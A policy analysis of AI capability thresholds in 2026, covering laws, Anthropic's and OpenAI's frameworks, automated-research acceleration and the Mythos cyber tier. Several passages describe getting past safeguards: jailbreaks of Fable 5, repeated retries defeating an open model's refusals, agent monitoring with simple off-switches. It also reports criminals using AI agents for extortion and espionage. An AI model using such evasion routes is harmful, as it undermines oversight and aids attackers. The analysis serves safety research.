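Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can build, though it makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford to comply. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a model with 10^27 FLOP without counting as a large developer. A company that earned its first $2 billion in 2027 would not face the main duties until January 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. New York's original test, more than $100 million spent on compute, would probably have covered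 both companies. Lawmakers agreed to replace it with the revenue test when the governor signed the bill, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment became law in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

### Have regulators changed the numbers?

As of July 27, 2026, the EU AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, although amendments had changed other parts of the law. The Commission can revise the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

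The American states have made revision harder, because their agencies can only recommend changes to lawmakers. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first review by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor compute over capability tests, which are harder to run and come later. New York's first report is due in 2028. Illinois's is due by January 2029, two years after the state's first duties begin. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold at the slower of the two rates above.

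The federal government has abandoned compute as a trigger. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead tells agencies to build classified tests of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a system a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order forbids using these provisions to create a mandatory license. The tests measure danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but they cover only cyberattacks, and outsiders can't check where the government has set the threshold.

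## What happened when models came close to the thresholds?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether their models had reached thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Their tests were inconclusive in all three areas, so their decisions depended largely on how each company handled uncertainty.

### Biology: safeguards without proof of danger

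Anthropic originally built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic later concluded that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

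Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a requirement just before it has to meet it.

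From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic, a total of 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows who they are, so the added risk was probably modest. But anyone who knew only that ASL-3 was active would have overestimated how complete the protection was.

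### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. The models passed most of the tests that its staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It also couldn't make a convincing case that the risk was high, because a model that answers biology questions well may not be much help to someone in a laboratory.

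Anthropic supported a large trial to test whether AI models help inexperienced people do laboratory work. The research organization Active Site ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

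About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole process, so AI gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval is consistent with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. The main outcome was even less informative because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 70% of the time.

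The models in the trial were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. If time horizons were doubling every four months, they had roughly tripled between the experiment and the publication of its results. Anthropic gave this delay as one reason the results remained ambiguous.

The company faces a similar problem at its upper biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. It decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that this decision depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Human studies are probably more informative than automated tests, but they are hard to repeat for every new model.

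### Why Anthropic gave up binding levels

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its binding safety levels with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under the new policy, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe enough, but Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need.

Anthropic also introduced a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it sets goals and grades its own progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. The first was the February *Risk Report* (2026). The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer usually decide whether a report's argument is good enough. The policy requires outside review only if a model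 crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information essential to judging the risk. A trust that oversees the company can also request an outside review.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models by itself. The highest security standard from RAND, a research organization, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the states with the strongest cyber forces, and RAND describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this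 would defeat their purpose.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the policy at any time and judges the strength of its own arguments, so outsiders have to trust it. Mowshowitz also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends for everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

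Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to give up binding levels, because Anthropic had already dealt with it at ASL-3 by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. The difficulty of meeting higher levels is a better reason. Anthropic could manage the ASL-3 safeguards, so adopting them too early did little damage. At higher levels, a company that can't build the promised safeguards can keep its promise only by stopping, and Anthropic did not want to stop while less careful competitors continued. But that was also when a binding promise would have mattered most.

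### Cyber: OpenAI could not rule out Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical. This is the higher of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds and covers models that can attack well-defended systems largely by themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as Critical, but the results were too strong for it to rule this out.

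OpenAI tightened its security during Astra's development. It used isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and better protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also monitored Astra for risky actions and paused any work with the model that did not meet the new requirements. It planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test Astra's cyber abilities before release. The company also slowed the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and began rewriting its safety framework.

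Under OpenAI's framework, only Critical models need safeguards during development, so the company was treating Astra much as if it were Critical. OpenAI said it had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology skills. Both companies had therefore changed how their thresholds worked in practice. They added safeguards when they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold, without waiting for proof that it was above.

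This makes the trigger depend on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A company with poor tests will become unable to rule out danger sooner, so it will have to act sooner if it applies the rule honestly. That gives it a good reason to improve its tests, but it also gives a less careful company a reason to accept weak evidence that its model is harmless.

It is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed the Critical threshold. To confirm that it has, testers would have to show that it can defeat strong defenses in many real systems, which they can't attack without the owners' permission. Ruling it out is also hard, because a model that fails a test might have succeeded with more time or computing power.

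Simulated networks avoid the legal problem, but models eventually solve them all. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 11 completed runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 72%. A thousand successful runs would resolve that uncertainty, but they would not show how the model would perform against other networks or human defenders. The test is now so easy that it can't distinguish a very capable model from a Critical one.

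The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model under certain conditions, so Astra's later release does not show which level OpenAI settled on.

### AI research: a line at twice the normal pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be crossed in two ways. Models could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress. For an acceleration to count, it has to meet three conditions:

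- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally, if progress is a times as fast as normal,

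yearly gain = 9^a

The table applies this formula to the threshold and to the estimates that METR published in November 2026.

| Acceleration | What the figure represents | Yearly gain, if the normal gain is ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | low end of METR's overall judgment | 17-fold |
| 1.5 | low end of the interval from benchmark scores | 27-fold |
| 1.9 | central estimate from benchmark scores | 65-fold |
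| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 81-fold |
| 2.8 | high end of the interval from benchmark scores | 470-fold |
| 3 | high end of METR's overall judgment | 729-fold |

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision covers the case in which AI compensates for a slowdown. If research would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the normal pace, then AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic does not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because progress may continue at the same rate as before. It admits that the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of a runaway feedback loop, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

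### Had Anthropic crossed the line by July?

According to hugobowne's *Overview* of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Capability scores had started to rise faster, which Anthropic attributed to advances by human researchers. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate.

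In its next risk report, published on August 14 and covering the period up to July 15, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, than in earlier assessments because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

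Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Withholding it reduces the danger from outside misuse but does little about the risk from acceleration, because that acceleration comes from Anthropic's own use of its models.

One of the two documents METR published about Anthropic on November 5 was a review of the August report's section on automated research, based on the unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not.

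Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but readers of the public report alone could not have known that the figure was within 2% of the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The other document was the 11-week investigation that produced the estimate of 1.9. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, but it considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't be why it lasted. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the investigation alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the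 company had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into them, and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

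### Crossing the line on a forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the company's prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had decided the threshold was met.

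A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. This is compatible with the decision in the prospectus, because the system card concerns one model, while the decision rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

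Anthropic's policy allows this, because the company only has to expect a doubling. Allowing it makes sense, because a company that waits for benchmark scores to show a faster pace will act too late, after researchers have already done the work that produced the speedup.

But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

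Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had once hoped that crossing a threshold would give it a chance to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it disclosed this crossing in an amendment to a share offering worth up to $64.4 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives details of the offering.

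### What did crossing it require?

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, assess its models' goals and behavior systematically, and improve its own attempts to defeat its safeguards. It also intends to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything".

In August the company was still some way from that state. According to rud.is (2026), which summarizes the risk report, Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents flagged about 50 sequences of actions a week for people to review, but it did not cover all use of agents, and there were simple ways to turn it off.

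Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to steal its models or get around their safeguards. It should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

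Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. This definition is now awkward because Anthropic has decided that its overall pace meets the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 does not. The policy leaves unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The wording about models that will soon exist seems to cover the company's forecast, but the promise still applies only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead.

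A binding rule would therefore have required a more definite answer. Under the present policy, the immediate effect of crossing the threshold is mostly more work on plans Anthropic had already announced, though outside review may also become mandatory.

### Large errors and late evidence

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, while METR's 95% interval for its similar estimate from benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval would have to be about 20 times narrower to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, this would take about 400 times as many models as METR had, which is more comparable models than any company will ever have.

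The choice of baseline adds more uncertainty, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the one used in the calculation, an acceleration of 1.97 falls to 1.64. The data are probably good enough to distinguish a slight acceleration from a tripling, but not to show whether Anthropic's acceleration was above or below 2 in July.

A safety margin would have made the exact figure less important. If missing a dangerous acceleration is 100 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, and the interval reflects the usual error, a company should act when the measured acceleration reaches about 1.4. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote about METR's report. The decision would then have been the same whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

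A margin works only if the company treats doubt as a reason to act, and Anthropic has done so inconsistently. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to influence people in damaging ways. In the model's system card, Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Those are fair criticisms of the test, but when the company's biology tests were also inconclusive in 2025, it activated ASL-3.

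Even a precise capability index would also reveal a speedup only after a delay. Suppose the index normally rises by 13.6 points a year, the pace of Anthropic's leading models up to February 2026, and the pace then doubles. The gap between scores and the old trend grows by about 1.1 points a month. If individual models typically score within 2 points of the trend, it takes about three and a half months for the gap to reach 4 points and be distinguishable from normal variation. By then, the company has made seven months of progress at the old pace. The real delay is longer, because researchers need time to turn an idea into a finished model.

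Publication adds further delay. METR's figure of 1.97 described the situation on July 15, but the public didn't learn of it until November 5. In the meantime, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express.

Forecasts avoid this delay, but they can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

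## Should one model tier be treated as the decisive line?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's cyber skills. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision did not stem from its safety policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. It judged the risk of catastrophe low in the areas the policy does cover. "Mythos-class" has since become a tier of its own, and both Anthropic and the US government have treated it as a dividing line.

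### The case for holding the model back

The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, so defenders needed a head start on finding and fixing flaws. Under the program of the same name, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

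The gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was unusually wide. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test on 50 known flaws in the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. Anthropic designed and ran the test, started every attempt from a known crash, and removed some of Firefox's defenses. Real attacks would be harder, but both models faced the same conditions, so a line between them would separate two very different levels of skill.

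General release came nine weeks after the announcement. The PHP emergency gives a rough idea of how much patching can happen in that time. About 63% of PHP servers were still vulnerable two weeks after the patch. If that share kept falling by the same proportion every two weeks, about 12% would still be vulnerable after nine weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the patch is ready on the first day and that owners don't lose interest, as many did with PHP.

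Most of the flaws found through Glasswing had no patch on the first day. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. But verifying, disclosing and fixing the flaws had become the bottleneck, and Help Net Security reports that no human had checked most of them. The delay therefore probably provided less protection than one would expect from the number of discoveries.

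### What the wider release showed

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough, but outsiders could not see what had changed.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic says that when Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would work on almost any request, and found none. AISI made progress toward one in a brief test.

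On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. According to American Companies, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 produce dangerous material about software flaws. A new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of tests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards. Public access resumed on July 1.

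The order applied to the whole tier, so it also cut off the vetted defenders Anthropic had built Mythos 5 for. Some of them regained access only after the government approved them on June 26.

To release Mythos 5, Anthropic changed who could use the model and what the classifiers blocked. It did not make the model less capable, and Mythos 5 was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. The April decision therefore looks defensible as a way to gain time for safeguards. We can't tell from the later release whether an unrestricted launch in April would have caused a disaster, because the public has only had the version with safeguards.

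### One name, several levels of ability

The name "Mythos Preview" covers at least two checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of development), and the later one did better in AISI's simulated attacks. AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier ability can change meaningfully without a new release.

The April checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs and the early one in 3 of 10, which is weak evidence that they differ. If both had the same true completion rate, the April checkpoint would still do at least this much better about one time in five. Epoch AI's cyber index is stronger evidence, since the early checkpoint scores close to GPT-5.5 on it and the April one scores well above both.

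This creates a problem for anyone who draws the line at "Mythos". If the early checkpoint is dangerous enough to count, so is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public. If only the April checkpoint counts, some versions of Mythos Preview fall below the line. A regulator could avoid this by naming a checkpoint and requiring new tests after each substantial update, but the line would then depend on test results instead of the model's name.

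### Could small open models do the same?

The startup AISLE published the best-known evidence that weaker models share some of Mythos Preview's capabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a system that uses many models to find and fix security flaws.

AISLE tested eight inexpensive models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, giving them only the function that contained it. In the prompt, AISLE explained that the function handled data from the network and identified the value an attacker could control. All eight models found the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that costs $0.11 per million tokens. For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, AISLE also pointed to the comparison that goes wrong, but only one of the eight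 models recovered the whole chain of reasoning.

Recognizing a flaw in isolated code is much easier than finding it in a full codebase. The testers had already picked out the right function from millions of lines, and they knew the correct answer. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has to check every function and work out which of the reported flaws are real.

In AISLE's follow-up test, six models each examined the FreeBSD function three times before the fix and three times after it. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. At that rate, scanning a program with one flaw in every 1,000 functions would produce about 666 false alarms for each real flaw.

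The code-scanning company Semgrep tried a harder version in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None found either flaw completely in eight attempts. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time, but when given only the relevant function, it explained the flaw fully once and mostly the other seven times.

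But the results from Semgrep's simple request probably understate what a skilled user could achieve. Vidoc Security split the code into chunks and gave the models a structured review procedure. With this help, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw every time but got only partway on two other flaws.

In *System Over Model*, Fort reports that AISLE also built a simple scanner that reads whole files and filters its own findings. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18. AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, which produced hundreds of candidates. The company closely reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising, and some were real, previously unknown bugs. The tests and the scan together cost less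 than $100 in model fees. Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL.

Together, these tests show that cheap models could already do much of the work of finding flaws, given a good system around them and people to check the results. They provide much less evidence about exploits. AISLE asked its models to describe how an attack might work, not to build one. None arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a tight space limit in the FreeBSD attack. Fort thinks this kind of inventive engineering is what really distinguishes Mythos-class models. The overlap therefore weakens the case for a line based on finding flaws more than the case for one based on exploiting them.

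### How soon do other developers catch up?

A restriction on one company's model works only until others match it. GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that by late June, the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small preview for national security reasons. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but its closest rival already seemed much nearer than that.

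Open-weight models matter more for misuse, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with older closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

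AISI warns that this does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump. Since that model was about seven months ahead of the trend, open models that keep following the old trend would take about seven months longer to reach it. The table shows the resulting range of dates.

| Assumption | When an open model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| The recent lag of 4 to 7 months applies | August to November 2026 |
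| The 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months applies | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Open models stay 4 to 7 months behind the old trend | March to June 2027 |

The July test of Kimi K3 is useful evidence because its developer had said it would release the model's weights at the end of that month. Three months after Anthropic's announcement, this leading open-weight contender got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulated attack and fell well short of even the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

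The lag is a reason to give a restriction an end date, but the restriction is still valuable if defenders use the several extra months to fix what they have found. However, a line defined by Anthropic's product names would not cover an open model with the same skills. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

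### One label for several risks

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Mythos 5 in each of four areas. In automated research, the model was well below the level of the company's human engineers. It was capable enough to need safeguards against misuse for known biological and chemical weapons. It did not cross the threshold for new ones, though Anthropic found this much harder to judge than it had for earlier models. In cyberattacks, it was the most capable model the company had tested.

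A single tier can't represent how a model's abilities vary between fields. If one model is better at cyberattacks and another at biology, neither belongs in a higher tier. A regulator who assigned each model to the tier of its most dangerous ability would restrict a strong hacking model's harmless work in medicine. A regulator who averaged its abilities instead could miss a severe danger in one field.

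Anthropic's access rules already treat cybersecurity and biology separately. Approved security organizations receive Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For biology researchers, the company planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Since October, its program for security professionals has also covered Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are outside the Mythos tier. Access to advanced cyber abilities now depends on the user's work as well as the model.

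### More money, better tools and more agents

The same model can also do more when it is allowed to use more tokens. AISI limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved all six on every attempt. Recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a comparison at a low token limit can hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

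Price also affects what users can do with a model tier. Mythos 5 cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview had nine weeks earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a user could run about 45 copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus 4.5.

Running many copies of a model helps most when the work divides into independent pieces. AISLE's scanner can examine 100 files at once and get through 1,000 in about ten minutes. In a long attack, by contrast, every copy may get stuck at the same step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's simulated attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the necessary cyber skill or had trouble sustaining a long plan. More copies would do little to make up for a missing skill, but better planning tools might fix trouble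 with long plans.

### Harm below the line

Criminals and spies were using weaker models well before Mythos Preview. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in one month of 2025, demanding up to $500,000. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign.

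These cases show that a model can cause serious harm without reaching the Mythos tier. That tier may still be more dangerous, since a stronger model could have made the same attackers more successful. But if people treat one tier as decisive, they may stop watching the models below it, which are cheaper and available to many more people.

Above the line, harm also depends on access, and Anterola and colleagues propose a release-condition factor that reflects this. *CENTRY* (2026) likewise argues that a model's risk changes with how people deploy it, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can carry very different risks.

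### Judging each model only against the last

Having no fixed line is also dangerous. Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that companies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

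The choice of baseline has a large effect. Suppose each new model raises total risk by 20%, and a company releases any model that adds less than 25% to the risk from existing ones. It would approve ten models in a row, raising total risk to 6.2 times its starting level. The tenth model alone would add slightly more risk than the original total. If the company had kept comparing total risk with the original level, it would have stopped at the second model, which brings the total increase to 44%.

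*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing Alaga and Chen (2025), calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk across the industry grows undetected. Some policies allow it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that some companies may weaken their protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to.

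Marginal risk is still useful for making a single decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. But a series of decisions that are each reasonable can leave everyone much less safe, especially if the first release was a mistake.

A baseline can also drift when official categories depend on the current frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes strict checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. Since the frontier keeps advancing, an open model with all the cyber skill of Mythos Preview could eventually qualify for the lighter checks. A fixed reference point would prevent this, and Mythos Preview's results on named tests could provide one.

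### Which objections defeat a single tier?

Two of these objections rule out a single decisive tier, and better measurement would not answer them. A model's abilities are uneven, so it can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another. The same model also needs different rules depending on who can use it and with what safeguards.

The others only call for care. A regulator can test each important version to account for differences between checkpoints, and can fix spending and tools in the test to control for their effects. Because cheaper models overlap in ability, the line has to be defined by something they can't do, such as building working exploits. The lag behind the frontier limits how long a restriction is useful, and past incidents are a reason to keep monitoring weaker models. With those precautions, Anthropic's decision in April was a reasonable temporary restriction on one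 ability, but it doesn't justify treating everything called "Mythos" as dangerous or everything else as safe.

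## What could supplement or replace fixed capability thresholds?

Fixed capability thresholds had problems in 2026 because models solved tests before anyone could tell how dangerous the models were, and because evidence about automated research reached the public months late. Most proposed alternatives still use a threshold, but they measure something else or change what happens when a model reaches it.

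| Proposal | What someone has to measure | Who could check it | When it acts | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limits | How well a model predicts text | Anyone with access to the model and a common set of texts | During initial training | Improve the model in later training instead |
| Waiting periods | When a new model starts helping to build the next | Evaluators who can see internal use | After each major advance | Label capability work as safety work |
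| Safety cases and risk reports | How strong an argument is | Reviewers who can see all the evidence | Before training or release, or on a fixed schedule | Leave out awkward evidence |
| Graded levels | Several degrees of ability | Independent testers | At the lowest level | Argue for a lower level |
| Rules on automated development | How much of the work people direct | Evaluators inside the company | Before AI builds its own successor | Have a person approve everything unread |

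### Limits on perplexity

In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. They would combine perplexity with other measurements. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes one of his milestones, a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

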